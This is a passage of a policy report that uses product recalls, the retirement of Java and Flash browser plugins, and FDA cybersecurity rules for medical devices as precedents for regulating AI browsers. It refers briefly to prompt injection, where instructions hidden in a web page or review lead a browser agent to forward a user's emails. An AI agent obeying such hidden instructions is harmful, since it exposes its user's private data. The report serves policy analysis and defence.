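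Of the four cases, this one most resembles a vulnerability in an AI product. A demonstration alone prompted the recall, though no one had been harmed. However, the company already had a fix, and people could still drive their cars during the recall.

### Tesla's Autosteer recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars because of Autosteer, a feature that helps steer the car but requires the driver to pay attention at all times. Tesla sent the remedy over the internet, and owners could keep driving and using Autosteer.

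NHTSA had been investigating since August 2021, initially because of eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's later review of 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of a Tesla hit something in its path, and 13 of those crashes were fatal. In 109 cases the agency could measure how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 of those an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see it.

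NHTSA also compared Tesla with other companies that sold similar systems. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver's attention with a system that drivers could use very freely. This comparison gave the agency a reason to act against Tesla rather than the whole category.

Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis but agreed to a recall to settle the investigation. Its update added more prominent alerts and extra checks, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. About 90% of the 2,031,220 cars had the update by the end of March 2024, and 98.8% had it by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

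Almost every car got the remedy, but NHTSA soon doubted that it was good enough. In April 2024 the agency opened a new investigation (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, NHTSA, 2024). It had identified 20 crashes after the update that raised concerns, and it noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. When the agency tested cars with the camera covered, it found no difference in when driver warnings began before and after the update (*NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults*, PropertyCasualty360, 2024).

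Twenty crashes among two million cars do not prove that the remedy failed, because the count excludes any crashes the update prevented. The camera test is more troubling because it suggests that one safeguard had not improved under the conditions the agency tested.

Other remote fixes have had mixed results. In June 2026 NHTSA closed its investigation of a power-steering fault in about 376,000 Teslas after a software recall (Quartz, 2026). That November the agency was examining a software fix Waymo had made after its driverless cars committed school-bus violations. Most of the incidents had happened after the fix, according to CBT News' *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla Actually Smart Summon*.

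A recall's completion rate is the share of recalled products that have received a remedy, whether or not the remedy works. The maker of a hosted AI service can update it for nearly all users within hours, so a high completion rate would be little evidence that the flaw is fixed. A regulator would need to test the product again after the update.

### Are bans on AI companions really recalls?

Bernstein (2026) applies the idea of a recall to AI companion chatbots in *From Bans to Recalls*, a brief the Brookings Institution published in May. Several proposed US laws would stop companies from offering such chatbots to children, and both supporters and opponents tend to call these proposals bans. Bernstein argues that they work as recalls, because they would remove unsafe designs from the market for children until companies had made them safe. Customer-service bots and travel planners could stay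 on the market.

Bernstein also argues that the power to order recalls matters mainly because companies that know an agency has it have a reason to test their products carefully and fix problems themselves. Manufacturers start most recalls of cars and medical devices themselves. A company that makes its chatbot less addictive may lose users to competitors that don't, and a rule that applies to every company removes that disadvantage. No US agency has an equivalent power over AI companions, so Bernstein wants Congress to create that power and require companies to report harm.

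The CPSC's record of 131 voluntary actions and very few mandatory cases is consistent with this argument, but it does not prove that the threat of an order caused the cooperation. Companies also fear lawsuits and bad publicity. Tesla's recall is better evidence, because the company recalled its cars while disputing the regulator's reasons. Yet NHTSA was investigating the remedy less than five months later. The power to order a recall may therefore make a company cooperate without ensuring that its fix is adequate.

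A product can be recalled or grounded before a remedy exists. Car companies may announce a recall before they have a repair, and regulators grounded the 737 MAX long before Boeing had finished one. The lack of a known remedy is therefore a weak objection to recalling AI companions. A separate objection is that they have no identified defect.

The part about the defect is stronger. The CPSC has to gather evidence that a particular product creates a substantial hazard, and some of the harms Bernstein describes could meet that standard. If a chatbot encourages a child to self-harm, or begs a user not to leave, investigators can record the conversation and the company can change the design. But she also wants companies to show that their chatbots do not disrupt children's social development. That harm might take years to appear, and she does not specify a test that would settle the question.

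Some bills also treat simulated companionship itself as the defect. A company could then offer its product to children again only if the product stopped being a companion. For companies that sell companionship, this is a ban on serving children, even if legislators call it a recall. California's law on toys with companion chatbots is even less like a recall, because it ends on a set date regardless of what the makers do.

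Users also lose just as much during a ban if it is called a recall. ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025), from a technology-policy think tank, argues that a ban would deprive young people of support that safe companions can provide at any hour. It cites a survey in which 72% of young people had tried an AI companion. Bernstein responds to such concerns by warning against delay. Adults have reacted with great distress when companies changed the personality of their AI companions, and she expects changes to become harder as more people form attachments. Early action also helps with products that people aren't emotionally attached to. Withholding an AI browser, for example, is less disruptive before companies have built their daily work around it.

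### What carries over to AI

Prompt injection meets the first half of the objection to Bernstein better than most harms from AI companions do, because the defect is easy to demonstrate, as Trail of Bits did with Comet. However, a complete fix may never come. Nobody had a finished repair for the 737 MAX when it was grounded in March 2019 either, but aircraft engineers could expect to find one.

The hoverboard standard accepted some remaining risk, and a standard for AI browsers could do the same by setting a maximum attack success rate, with accredited laboratories doing the testing. Makers could sell a browser only after it passed. This would be fairer than Gartner's advice to block all AI browsers.

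But a safety certificate would go out of date sooner for an AI browser than for a hoverboard, because attackers study defences and can try thousands of variations on an attack. A browser that resisted every attack in the laboratory in March might fail against a new one in April. The maker of a hosted browser agent can also replace the model behind it overnight, whereas a certified hoverboard keeps the same battery. A certificate for an AI browser would therefore need an expiry date, and the browser would need a new test after each major update.

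Regulators would also have less evidence of harm from browser agents than from hoverboards. People notice when a hoverboard burns down a house, and US law requires companies to report dangerous defects to the CPSC. Someone whose browser agent has forwarded an email to a stranger may never find out. Until browser makers are similarly required to report attacks, a low number of known victims will be weak evidence that the products are safe.

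The cases give only limited support for withholding a product when a flaw has been demonstrated but is not known to have harmed anyone. Fiat Chrysler acted without any known victims, but its recall was only a small burden on drivers. The CPSC threatened action against a whole product category after dozens of fires, and the FAA grounded the 737 MAX after 346 deaths. Severe harm did not always lead to a severe measure, since Tesla drivers kept Autosteer despite the fatal crashes. Taking AI browsers away from their users before any serious theft has come to light would go further than regulators did in any of these four cases.

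A hosted AI product is far easier to take out of use than a car or a hoverboard, and its maker can restore it as soon as it passes a test. Car owners often have to keep driving while they wait for a part, which is one reason regulators tolerate interim notices. The maker of a hosted agent has less excuse for sending users a warning and leaving a dangerous feature on. For agents that people install and run themselves, recall completion rates for cars are a more realistic guide.

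## How were insecure browser plugins retired?

Browser makers retired plugins from 2013 to 2021. At first they blocked dangerous versions of Java and Flash and lifted each block when a patch came out. New flaws kept appearing, so the makers began requiring a click before a plugin could run, announced dates for dropping plugins altogether, and gave websites time to move to features built into the browser. AI browsers also have a flaw that patches have not fixed, but they have no obvious replacement.

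### What a plugin was

A plugin was software from another company that a browser loaded to display things it could not display itself, such as video, games and animation. Adobe's Flash, Oracle's Java and Microsoft's Silverlight were the best known. Most plugins connected to Chrome and Firefox through NPAPI, an interface from 1995.

A browser restricts what an ordinary web page can do to the computer. A plugin was a separate program with much wider access, so a flaw in one could let an attacker take over the machine. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Plugins* (Grier, King and Wallach, 2009) cited 419 plugin vulnerabilities disclosed in a single year and noted that 99% of internet users had at least one plugin. At the time, Firefox and Internet Explorer had no control over what plugins did.

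Mozilla's *Putting Users in Control of Plugins* (2013) describes drive-by downloads, one of the most common attacks. When a user visited a page that called up a plugin with a known flaw, the browser loaded the plugin without asking, and malware could then install itself. Some of these pages were on legitimate sites that criminals had hacked. The woman in the inbox story was similarly vulnerable, since she only had to open the wrong page.

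Java was especially hard to secure. Its plugin ran small programs, called applets, from any website and was supposed to keep them away from the rest of the computer. A single mistake in enforcing those limits could let an attacker get around them.

### The Java emergency of January 2013

On 10 January 2013 the US government's computer emergency team warned of a flaw in Java 7. Its alert, *Oracle Java 7 Security Manager Bypass Vulnerability*, now hosted by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains that an applet could grant itself permission to run any code. Criminals were already using the flaw and had added it to exploit kits, ready-made packages of attacks. The team said it knew of no practical solution, according to MacRumors' *Apple Blocks Java 7 Plug-in on OS X* (2013).

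CISA's *CERT Releases Oracle Java 7 Security Advisory* (2013) advised people to disable Java in their browsers temporarily because of the number and severity of its flaws, including earlier ones. The government alert also predicted that researchers or attackers would find more.

By the next day Apple had remotely blocked the Java plugin on Macs. It changed a list on each computer to require a version number higher than any Oracle had released. Mozilla set Firefox to ask for a click before running recent versions of Java. A Mozilla security director told a reader of *Protecting Users Against Java Vulnerability* (Coates, 2013) that this included versions of Java 6 not implicated in the first reports, in case the flaw affected more versions.

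Oracle released a patch on 13 January. The new version number satisfied Apple's rule, and Java worked on Macs again within days. But on 18 January Mozilla extended its own block to the patched version, because Oracle had reportedly not fixed every part of the original flaw and code for attacking the new version was circulating.

A minimum version number is a release condition that a computer can check instantly, but like a recall's completion rate, it does not show that the fix works. MacRumors' *Apple Once Again Blocks Java 7 Web Plug-in* (2013) reported that Apple blocked Java a second time on 31 January, again by requiring a version just above the newest one.

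Oracle then released an update early to close at least 50 security holes, one of which attackers were already using, according to Krebs on Security (2013). After another patch later in February, the government's advice still included disabling Java in browsers (CISA's *Oracle Java Multiple Vulnerabilities*, 2013). Mozilla had dealt with a similar Java emergency the previous August. Each patch fixed particular vulnerabilities, but people had little reason to expect that no more patches would be needed.

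### Asking for a click

On 29 January 2013 Mozilla announced that Firefox would stop running most plugins automatically, even updated ones. Users would have to click to run a plugin on a page, or allow it permanently on that site.

Click-to-play works well against drive-by downloads. Someone reading a hacked news site has no reason to start Java there, so the attack never runs. It works less well if the attacker can persuade the user to click, for example by promising a video. In *Opt-in activation for plugins (aka click to play)*, Adamski (2012) told fellow Mozilla developers that the feature could not deal with every plugin risk by itself.

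Mozilla exempted the current version of Flash. Many websites used hidden Flash elements that visitors could not click (Tom's Hardware's *Mozilla*). Google later estimated that more than 90% of Flash on the web loaded behind the scenes, for purposes such as measuring page visits (Chrome Blog's *Flash and Chrome* (2016)). The exemption kept websites working but left users exposed to attacks on any Flash flaw that Adobe had not yet patched. Several commenters on Mozilla's announcement said Flash was the plugin that most needed blocking.

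An AI browser could also ask for a click, but it would have to ask before the agent opened the user's inbox or sent anything out. Asking whether the agent may start would not protect the woman in the inbox story, because she had asked it to read the page, whereas the user of a hacked page never wanted the plugin.

### How Chrome removed NPAPI

Google went further than Mozilla and decided to remove NPAPI, the interface that plugins used. *Saying Goodbye to Our Old Friend NPAPI* (Chromium Blog, September 2013) called NPAPI's design a leading cause of crashes and security incidents. Any plugin that relied on NPAPI would stop working in Chrome, whether or not Google had found a flaw in it.

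Google carried out the removal in stages.

1. In January 2014 Chrome began blocking NPAPI plugins by default. It temporarily exempted the most popular ones, except Java, which it already blocked for security reasons.
2. In mid-2014 Google deliberately made the block harder to bypass, to discourage developers from relying on NPAPI, as The Chromium Projects' *NPAPI deprecation* explains.
3. In January 2015 the exemptions were due to end.
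4. In April 2015 Google planned to turn NPAPI off, with an override for businesses and advanced users who were still waiting for a replacement.
5. In September 2015 it planned to remove the override too.

Google's original target was the end of 2014, but it had said the timing would depend on usage and feedback. *The Final Countdown for NPAPI* (Schuh, 2014) gave the share of Chrome users who launched each plugin in a month.

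| Plugin | September 2013 | October 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Silverlight | 15% | 11% |
| Unity (games) | 9.1% | 1.9% |
| Google Earth | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| Java | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| Google Talk | 8.7% | 7% |
| Facebook (video) | 6% | 3% |

Google cited this decline as a reason to continue. The figures are useful for identifying who still depended on the plugins, and Silverlight and Google Talk clearly still had many users. But Google had spent much of that year making plugins harder to run in Chrome, so the policy probably caused some of the decline. The figures also don't show how many people had found a replacement and how many had given up.

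### From blocking Flash to ending it

In July 2015 somebody broke into Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments, and published 400 gigabytes of its data. The data revealed three unpatched flaws in Flash. Adobe fixed one on 8 July. On 13 July, while attackers were exploiting the other two, Mozilla blocked every version of Flash in Firefox.

Willis (2015) writes in *Flash blocking, exploits, and replacements* that Mozilla normally blocked a plugin only when users could update to a safer version. When Mozilla blocked Flash, no safer version was available. Tripwire's *Mozilla Blocks All Versions of Adobe Flash* quotes a discussion at Mozilla about whether this would do more harm than letting millions of people keep using Flash. The block was fairly mild, because users could dismiss a warning and run Flash anyway.

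Mozilla's block on Flash was also temporary. In a support note, Mozilla promised to keep Flash deactivated only until Adobe released a version that fixed the known critical flaws (eWeek's *Mozilla Blocks Flash in Firefox Thanks to Unpatched Zero-Days* (2015)). Several news outlets mistook the block for a permanent ban, partly because Facebook's security chief, Alex Stamos, had just called on Adobe to announce an end date for Flash and on browser makers to disable it on that date. Mozilla had already used its blocklist on Flash six times that year.

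An emergency block like this withholds a plugin until a flaw is fixed. Retirement is closer to a ban, because once a browser maker has removed support for a plugin, its developer cannot restore it by fixing the next flaw. The case for retirement therefore rests on a product's whole record, and Flash's record was poor. Researchers identified 63 vulnerabilities in it in 2017 alone, 57 of them critical, according to Recorded Future's *Adobe Flash Vulnerabilities*.

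By then Google had begun to reduce Chrome's use of Flash. In September 2016 Chrome started blocking Flash that ran unseen in the background. *Roll-out plan for HTML5 by Default* (Deily, 2016) then set out how Chrome would turn Flash off unless the user allowed it on a site. Google started with 1% of users of the current version and planned to include everyone by February 2017. Chrome would first ask for permission only on sites the user had never visited, then on more familiar ones, and on all sites from October. The gradual roll-out gave Google time to notice problems and kept users from getting too many prompts at once.

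On 25 July 2017 Adobe announced that it would stop updating and distributing Flash at the end of 2020. It coordinated the announcement with Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, and promised regular security patches until then (Adobe's *Flash & the Future of Interactive Content*).

Adobe ended support for Flash Player on 31 December 2020, and from 12 January 2021 the player blocked Flash content. Adobe (2021) said that more than three years' notice had been enough. The block mattered because an unsupported copy would never get another patch. Adobe also urged people to uninstall the player and removed its download pages.

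Retiring a plugin took much longer than blocking one in an emergency, and users remained at risk in the meantime. Two years after Stamos asked for an end date, Adobe announced one that was nearly three and a half years away.

### Where the attacks went

Flash use fell long before Adobe switched it off. The share of Chrome's daily desktop users who visited a site with Flash fell from more than 80% in 2014 to 17% in July 2017 (Laforge, *So long, and thanks for all the Flash*, 2017), and to under 8% by early 2018 (The Loop, *Flash usage declines from 80% in 2014 to under 8% today*, 2018).

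Attackers had relied heavily on both plugins. In 2013, Java was the target of 90.52% of the attempts to exploit vulnerabilities that the security company Kaspersky detected among its users. The network equipment company Cisco found Java exploits behind 93% of the signs of compromise it recorded as of May 2014.

Java then became less prominent in attacks, and a later Cisco report found that it accounted for only one of the ten flaws exploited most in 2014. This is consistent with the 93% figure, which counts traces of attacks rather than flaws, because a single flaw can leave many traces. Cisco attributed the decline to fewer urgent flaws in Oracle's software, stronger controls in its newest version, and browsers blocking old versions. Chrome still supported NPAPI throughout 2014, so the final removal of that support cannot explain the decline that year.

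Flash replaced Java as the main target. The security company Recorded Future ranked the flaws that criminals used most, and Flash accounted for eight of the top ten in 2015, six in 2016, three in 2017 and one in 2018. *Microsoft Targeted by 8 of 10 Top Vulnerabilities in 2018* lists five flaws in Microsoft Office and three in Internet Explorer among the other nine that year. Attackers could exploit an Office flaw by emailing someone a document, without using a browser plugin.

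These rankings do not show that retiring Flash pushed attackers towards Office. A top ten always has ten entries, so Microsoft's share would have risen as Flash's fell even if attacks on Office had stayed the same. Recorded Future also changed its method, adding phishing attacks in 2017 and remote-control malware in 2018, and both changes may have raised Office flaws in the rankings. It based the lists on mentions in places such as criminal forums and code repositories, and did not count victims.

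Overall harm may have fallen as well. Recorded Future counted 62 new exploit kits in 2016, 10 in 2017 and 5 in 2018. But existing kits stayed in use and gained new attacks, and the company attributed the decline partly to more secure browsers and to criminals choosing their victims more carefully. It thought declining use was probably the main reason attackers lost interest in Flash. That would give browser makers some of the credit, because their restrictions gave websites a reason to drop Flash. Websites also had other reasons, including speed and battery life, and the sources here are not enough to separate the effects.

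### Complaints and suspicions

The emergency blocks immediately disrupted some businesses. Apple gave no warning of its second Java block, and computers in the Associated Press photo department stopped working because they relied on a Java program to manage and distribute pictures, according to MPR News' *Apple blocks Java on Macs for security* (2013). The agency found workarounds and expected to recover by the end of the day. Rich (2013), in *Apple blocks vulnerable Java plugin*, called the block draconian but a good move, and thought Apple should have told users.

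People who commented on Mozilla's January block reported that they could not print postage labels, play games they had paid for, or use a work site that handled medical benefits. Some had clicked to allow Java and found that it still did not run. These complaints are not a measure of how common the problems were, since people whose browsers worked had little reason to write. But several said they had switched to Internet Explorer, where Java still ran, so the block took up their time without removing the risk.

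Businesses also wanted exceptions. A commenter on Mozilla's broader plan warned that without a way to exempt trusted sites, companies would turn off Firefox's blocklist completely. Google's temporary override for businesses dealt with this problem, but it left companies that used it exposed for longer.

Retirement did more lasting damage to old material. Adobe acknowledged that businesses in gaming, education and video had been built around Flash. Its *Flash the Future of Interactive Content for eLearning* (2017) advised course makers on what to do. A company could pay to convert a course it still sold, but an old free game might have nobody left to convert it. Volunteers saved some of this work. Data Horde's *A Preview of the Flash Kill Switch* directed readers to Ruffle and Flashpoint, two projects that keep Flash content usable.

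Some users suspected that browser makers were acting in their own interest. Google's plan spared the copy of Flash built into Chrome because it did not use NPAPI. It used an interface that Google had developed and other browsers were slow to adopt, according to Creative Bloq's *Google Chrome dumps old plugins*. Google also recommended its own Native Client and Chrome Apps to developers as alternatives. It dropped NPAPI on Linux in April 2014, well before it did so on other systems, and one Linux user complained on a developers' forum that Google had picked the least popular platform to go first (7th... (2014), in *Chrome for Linux planning to drop NPAPI support as soon as April*).

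Google's plan served its interests, but it also cut off Google Earth and Google Talk, two of the six most popular plugins on Google's list. The security argument also had support from outside the company, including the government's Java alerts. A browser maker with a commercial motive can still be right about a flaw, but the motive makes its choice of exemptions worth checking.

### Did the web have a substitute?

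In 2015, alternatives to Flash were only partly ready. Many large video sites could already play video through HTML5, the newer version of the language used to write web pages, but many others could not. Facebook still used Flash for embedded videos even as its security chief called for an end to it. The programming site GitHub used Flash for a button that copied text, because the web standard for doing this was still a draft. Mozilla had spent three years on Shumway, a safer program for running existing Flash content, but progress was slow.

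By 2017 Adobe considered the replacements good enough. HTML5 could play video and sound, WebGL could draw three-dimensional graphics, and WebAssembly could run demanding programs such as games at high speed. All three were open standards built into browsers, so browser makers could restrict and repair them without waiting for Adobe. They removed the need for a separate program with its own access to the computer, although browsers still had security flaws, as the Internet Explorer flaws in the 2018 ranking show.

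The replacements also made Flash's retirement easier for Adobe to accept. Adobe sold tools for making animation and video, and its Animate program could already produce HTML5 content, so the company could give up the Flash player and keep many of the customers who had used it.

Other tools can do some of what AI browsers do. A person can paste an article into an ordinary chat window for a summary. For bookings and purchases, a website could offer agents a connection that accepts only a date, a destination and a payment limit. The agent would not have to read the whole page, although a hotel review or a message received through the connection could still contain hidden instructions.

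Neither option replaces an agent that can work on any website. People who used Flash to watch video did not care which program played it, so browser makers could replace Flash and keep the video. People want an AI browser to read unfamiliar pages and act on what it finds, and that ability also lets an instruction hidden in a page reach their email. A safer product would have to give up some of that ability, for instance by keeping the agent out of logged-in accounts while it reads pages from strangers.

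The retirement of Flash is therefore a weak precedent for removing AI browsers altogether. It supports a more gradual approach, in which makers turn off the riskiest uses first and remove others as substitutes appear. The emergency blocks are a closer precedent for responding to a sudden attack on one browser, if its maker can produce a better version and somebody tests it before the block ends.

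## How do medical device rules treat a device that can be hacked?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a new medical device off the market if its maker has not made it secure enough. Once patients depend on a device, the agency usually leaves it in use while the maker repairs it, because going without a device such as a pacemaker may endanger a patient more than the risk of hacking does. In a few cases the FDA has told people to stop using a device that could be hacked, mainly when a safer replacement was available. These cases differ from the hoverboard campaign and the grounding of the 737 MAX because the FDA knew of no injuries when it acted.

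### Before a device goes on sale

In December 2022 Congress added a cybersecurity section, 524B, to the main US law on medical devices. It applies to a "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. FDA's current guidance for applicants, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), treats a device with Bluetooth or a USB port as able to connect to the internet, even if the maker never meant it to go online.

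A company that applies to sell a cyber device has three main duties.

1. It must submit a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after the device is on sale, including a procedure for disclosing them.
2. It must have processes that give a reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. These include releasing patches on a regular cycle and, for critical vulnerabilities, as soon as possible.
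3. It must provide a software bill of materials, which is a list of the device's software components, including those from other suppliers.

How often a device should get regular patches depends on the risk. A hacked surgical robot could do far more harm than a hacked thermometer, so the robot may need patches more often. But FDA guidance warns that a seemingly harmless device can give an attacker a way into other equipment on the same network.

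The FDA can refuse an application over a security gap. Many devices reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The FDA's guidance gives the example of alarm software for a central nursing station that lacks the encryption needed to protect against a recently discovered threat. The FDA might ask for more test data. If the data were inadequate, it would probably find that the software was not substantially equivalent to the older product, and the maker could not sell it through 510(k).

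A device cannot launch until the FDA, the named tester, finds a "reasonable assurance" that it is secure. That finding is a judgment rather than a score. The agency does not expect perfection, and its overview page, *Cybersecurity*, says that threats and vulnerabilities cannot be eliminated.

Section 524B took effect on 29 March 2023 and applies when a company submits an application. A device already on sale comes under it only if the maker later changes the device enough to need a new application. Many older devices therefore remain in use without having met these requirements.

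### Recalls and the health hazard evaluation

When a maker recalls a device, the FDA decides how serious the recall is, after a committee of its scientists carries out a health hazard evaluation. Federal regulations list six factors for the committee to consider:

- whether the product has already caused disease or injury
- whether existing conditions could expose people to the hazard
- which groups face the greatest risk, such as children or surgical patients
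- how serious the harm would be
- how likely the harm is
- what the immediate and long-term consequences would be

A Class I recall covers products with a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm. Class II covers products that may cause temporary or reversible harm, or that have only a remote chance of causing serious harm. Class III covers products that are unlikely to harm anyone's health.

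A recall's class indicates how dangerous the product is, but does not determine whether people have to stop using it. Two recalls of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids into the body, illustrate this, though neither concerned hacking. A software fault could make ICU Medical's Plum Duo pump unresponsive, and 24x7, a trade magazine, reported that the FDA had put the recall in Class I, the most serious type. But according to FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction*, the company would correct the pumps without removing them from hospitals. In another Class I recall, Baxter told customers to take certain pumps out of use, according to FDA's *Update on Alert*.

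Past injuries are only one of the six factors, so the FDA can act before an attacker has hurt anyone. The likelihood of harm is harder to judge for hacking than for a mechanical fault. Engineers can estimate a battery's failure rate from past failures, but a device that nobody has attacked may become a target as soon as someone publishes a way to hack it.

### Controlled and uncontrolled risk

The FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) recommends that makers classify the risk from each vulnerability as controlled or uncontrolled. The risk is controlled if the chance of harm to patients is acceptably low given existing safeguards.

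The maker first assesses how easily someone could exploit the vulnerability. A standard scoring system accounts for whether the attacker can work over a network or needs physical access to the device, how complex the attack is, and whether working attack code exists. If makers have no data on how likely an attack is, they may assume a reasonable worst case, or even that an attack is certain, but the FDA suggests using a scoring system instead.

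The maker then rates the severity of the harm, for instance on a five-level scale from inconvenience to death, and can plot the two results on a chart. Some cases will fall near the boundary, but the FDA still wants a definite answer, because the answer determines what the maker must do next.

If the risk is controlled, the maker can normally issue a routine patch without reporting it to the FDA or waiting for approval. If the risk is uncontrolled, the maker should fix it as quickly as possible and must report it. The FDA does not intend to enforce this reporting duty if four conditions hold:

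1. Nobody knows of any deaths or serious injuries linked to the vulnerability.
2. Within 30 days of learning about it, the maker warns users, identifies interim protections and draws up a plan to fix it.
3. Within 60 days, the maker distributes a fix that it has checked.
4. The maker actively takes part in an organisation that shares information about threats to medical devices.

The 30- and 60-day limits are conditions for exemption from reporting, not legal deadlines for repairing a device. But if a maker leaves an uncontrolled risk without any remedy, the FDA may treat the product as illegal and take enforcement action.

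In one of the FDA's examples, a company has no patch for a flaw that affects how its device performs. Within 30 days it tells hospitals to disconnect the device from their networks, which brings the risk under control. Hospitals can't work that way for long, so the company distributes a patch within 60 days.

Under this guidance, a maker may mitigate a vulnerability instead of removing it completely, as long as the mitigation reduces the risk to an acceptable level and doesn't introduce more risk than the vulnerability itself. The hoverboard standard also accepted some remaining risk.

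The FDA's definition of harm would fit AI browsers poorly. The guidance does not count the loss of confidential information as harm to a patient. In another of its examples, an attacker can read patients' records in a database but cannot change them, and the maker classifies the risk as controlled. By that standard, the theft of the woman's emails in the inbox story would need only a routine patch.

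### Banning a whole type of device

Section 516 of the same law lets the FDA ban a type of device, whoever makes it, if the agency finds that the device substantially deceives people or presents an "unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury". If a new label could solve the problem, the FDA must first give the maker a chance to relabel the device. The agency normally has to propose a regulation and consider public comments before a ban takes effect, but it can act at once if the danger is severe enough.

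The FDA used this power against powdered surgical gloves. Makers added powder so that the gloves would slide on easily, but it could inflame wounds and cause scar tissue to form after surgery. Powder on latex gloves also carried proteins into the air, which could set off allergic reactions. The agency proposed a ban in March 2016, and it took effect in January 2017. The ban also covered powdered examination gloves and the powder sold for surgical gloves.

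A warning label would not have protected patients, who don't choose their surgeon's gloves. By the time of the ban, powder-free gloves were also widely available, so hospitals could easily switch. The FDA had decided against a ban in 1997, partly because it feared a shortage of good gloves. The hazard was much the same when it later banned powdered gloves, but removing them was less likely to cause a shortage.

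The ban on powdered gloves was permanent, but companies could still sell gloves without the powder. Similarly, a ban on browser agents that read untrusted pages while logged in to a user's accounts would still let companies sell agents that did only one of these things.

The FDA has handled security flaws shared by several manufacturers' devices without banning the devices. In December 2021, attackers were exploiting a flaw in Log4j, a software component used in products from many industries, including medical devices. The FDA asked manufacturers to check whether their devices were affected and to develop a remedy. A software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product, makes that check easier. It would be less useful for prompt injection, which does not come from a single component that a manufacturer could replace.

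### Hospira's Symbiq pumps

Symbiq was a computerised infusion pump used mainly in hospitals. The security researcher Billy Rios found a flaw that, together with others already reported, let an attacker control the pump through a hospital's network and change a patient's dose. According to ICS-CERT's *Hospira Symbiq Infusion System Vulnerability* (2015), an advisory from the US government's industrial cybersecurity team, an attacker with medium skill could do this remotely.

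On 31 July 2015 the FDA urged hospitals to stop using Hospira's Symbiq infusion pump because of cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and to switch to other pumps as soon as possible. The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Hospira Symbiq Infusion System* (2015) says that neither the agency nor Hospira knew of any injuries or of any pump being hacked in a hospital. The law firm Snell & Wilmer called the alert unprecedented in *FDA Issues Unprecedented Alert Over Medical Device Cyber Security Risk*. Hospira objected that an attacker would first have to get through several layers of hospital security.

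The FDA suggested that hospitals disconnect the pumps from their networks while they arranged replacements. Staff would then have to update each pump's drug library by hand, which the FDA cautioned was laborious and prone to error. Disconnecting the pumps to protect patients from tampering could therefore also cause dosing errors.

The FDA's advice was easier to give because Hospira had already announced in 2013 that it would retire the Symbiq pump in May 2015 and remove it from the market by December. For the remaining months, Hospira was also offering an update that closed some of the routes into the pump, as Lincoln Daily News reported. Since the FDA was only giving advice, other sellers could still offer used pumps, and the agency strongly discouraged hospitals from buying them.

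Another Hospira pump, the LifeCare PCA, had a flaw that even a relatively unskilled attacker could exploit remotely, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2015). The FDA warned about the pump in May 2015 but did not tell hospitals to stop using it. This advice was milder than for the other pump, even though the attack was easier, perhaps because Hospira planned to keep supporting the LifeCare PCA and had already written a fix.

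### Abbott's pacemakers

In August 2017 the FDA announced a recall of about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers in the United States, but patients did not need to have them removed. An attacker could have used commercially available equipment to drain the battery or change the patient's heart rhythm. ICS-CERT's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) says that the attacker would need to be highly skilled and close to the patient. Abbott released an update, and an outside security company confirmed that it mitigated the flaws.

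Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute. CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears*, which reproduces the FDA's notice, gives failure rates from the company's earlier updates. The last column shows how many failures those rates would produce if every affected American patient had the update.

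| What could go wrong | Rate | Patients out of 465,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The pacemaker returns to its old software | 0.161% | About 750 |
| It loses its current settings | 0.023% | About 107 |
| It stops working completely | 0.003% | About 14 |

Complete failure could kill a patient whose heart depends on the pacemaker. The FDA therefore advised doctors to discuss the update with patients at their next regular visit and decide case by case. For patients who depended on their pacemakers, it suggested doing the update somewhere that could provide temporary pacing and a replacement device. It recommended against removing pacemakers as a precaution.

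The FDA approved a similar update for Abbott's implanted defibrillators in April 2018 (Mulero, 2018, *Abbott Extends Cybersecurity Patch to Implantable Defibrillators*). The Heart Rhythm Society (2018), a professional body, lists the recall as Class II. The recall also dealt with a battery problem.

Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) reports that doctors worldwide had updated about 406,000 pacemakers and defibrillators over the first two years, roughly 25% of those in use. Complications of any kind followed 0.032% of the updates, about 130 cases. Most were minor, such as discomfort while the device was in backup mode, but about 16 patients needed more surgery. Abbott attributed the operations on defibrillator patients to an existing hardware problem.

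By then the update had caused more known harm than hackers had, which explains why the FDA let doctors and patients weigh the risks for themselves instead of setting a deadline. The update may have been worthwhile anyway, since nobody can tell how many attacks might have followed if every pacemaker had stayed vulnerable. Abbott and the FDA were still recommending it to all eligible patients in 2019.

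Updating an AI browser usually carries no such danger, though it may disrupt people's work, as Fable 5's new filter did.

### Medtronic's insulin pumps

On 27 June 2019 the FDA announced that Medtronic was recalling several older models of its MiniMed insulin pumps because a person nearby could connect to a pump wirelessly and change its settings. FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) explains that too much insulin could cause dangerously low blood sugar, while cutting off the supply could lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening condition.

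Medtronic could not update these insulin pumps. The FDA advised patients to switch to better-protected models, and Medtronic provided alternative pumps. About 4,000 patients in the United States might be affected, according to the American College of Physicians' *Cybersecurity warning issued for certain insulin pumps* (2019). AACE's *FDA issues warning* (2019) noted that the FDA knew of no confirmed harm to patients.

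Three months earlier, however, the FDA had advised doctors and patients to keep using Medtronic's implanted heart devices, which also had vulnerabilities that the company had not yet patched. Replacing a heart implant requires surgery, unlike replacing an insulin pump worn outside the body.

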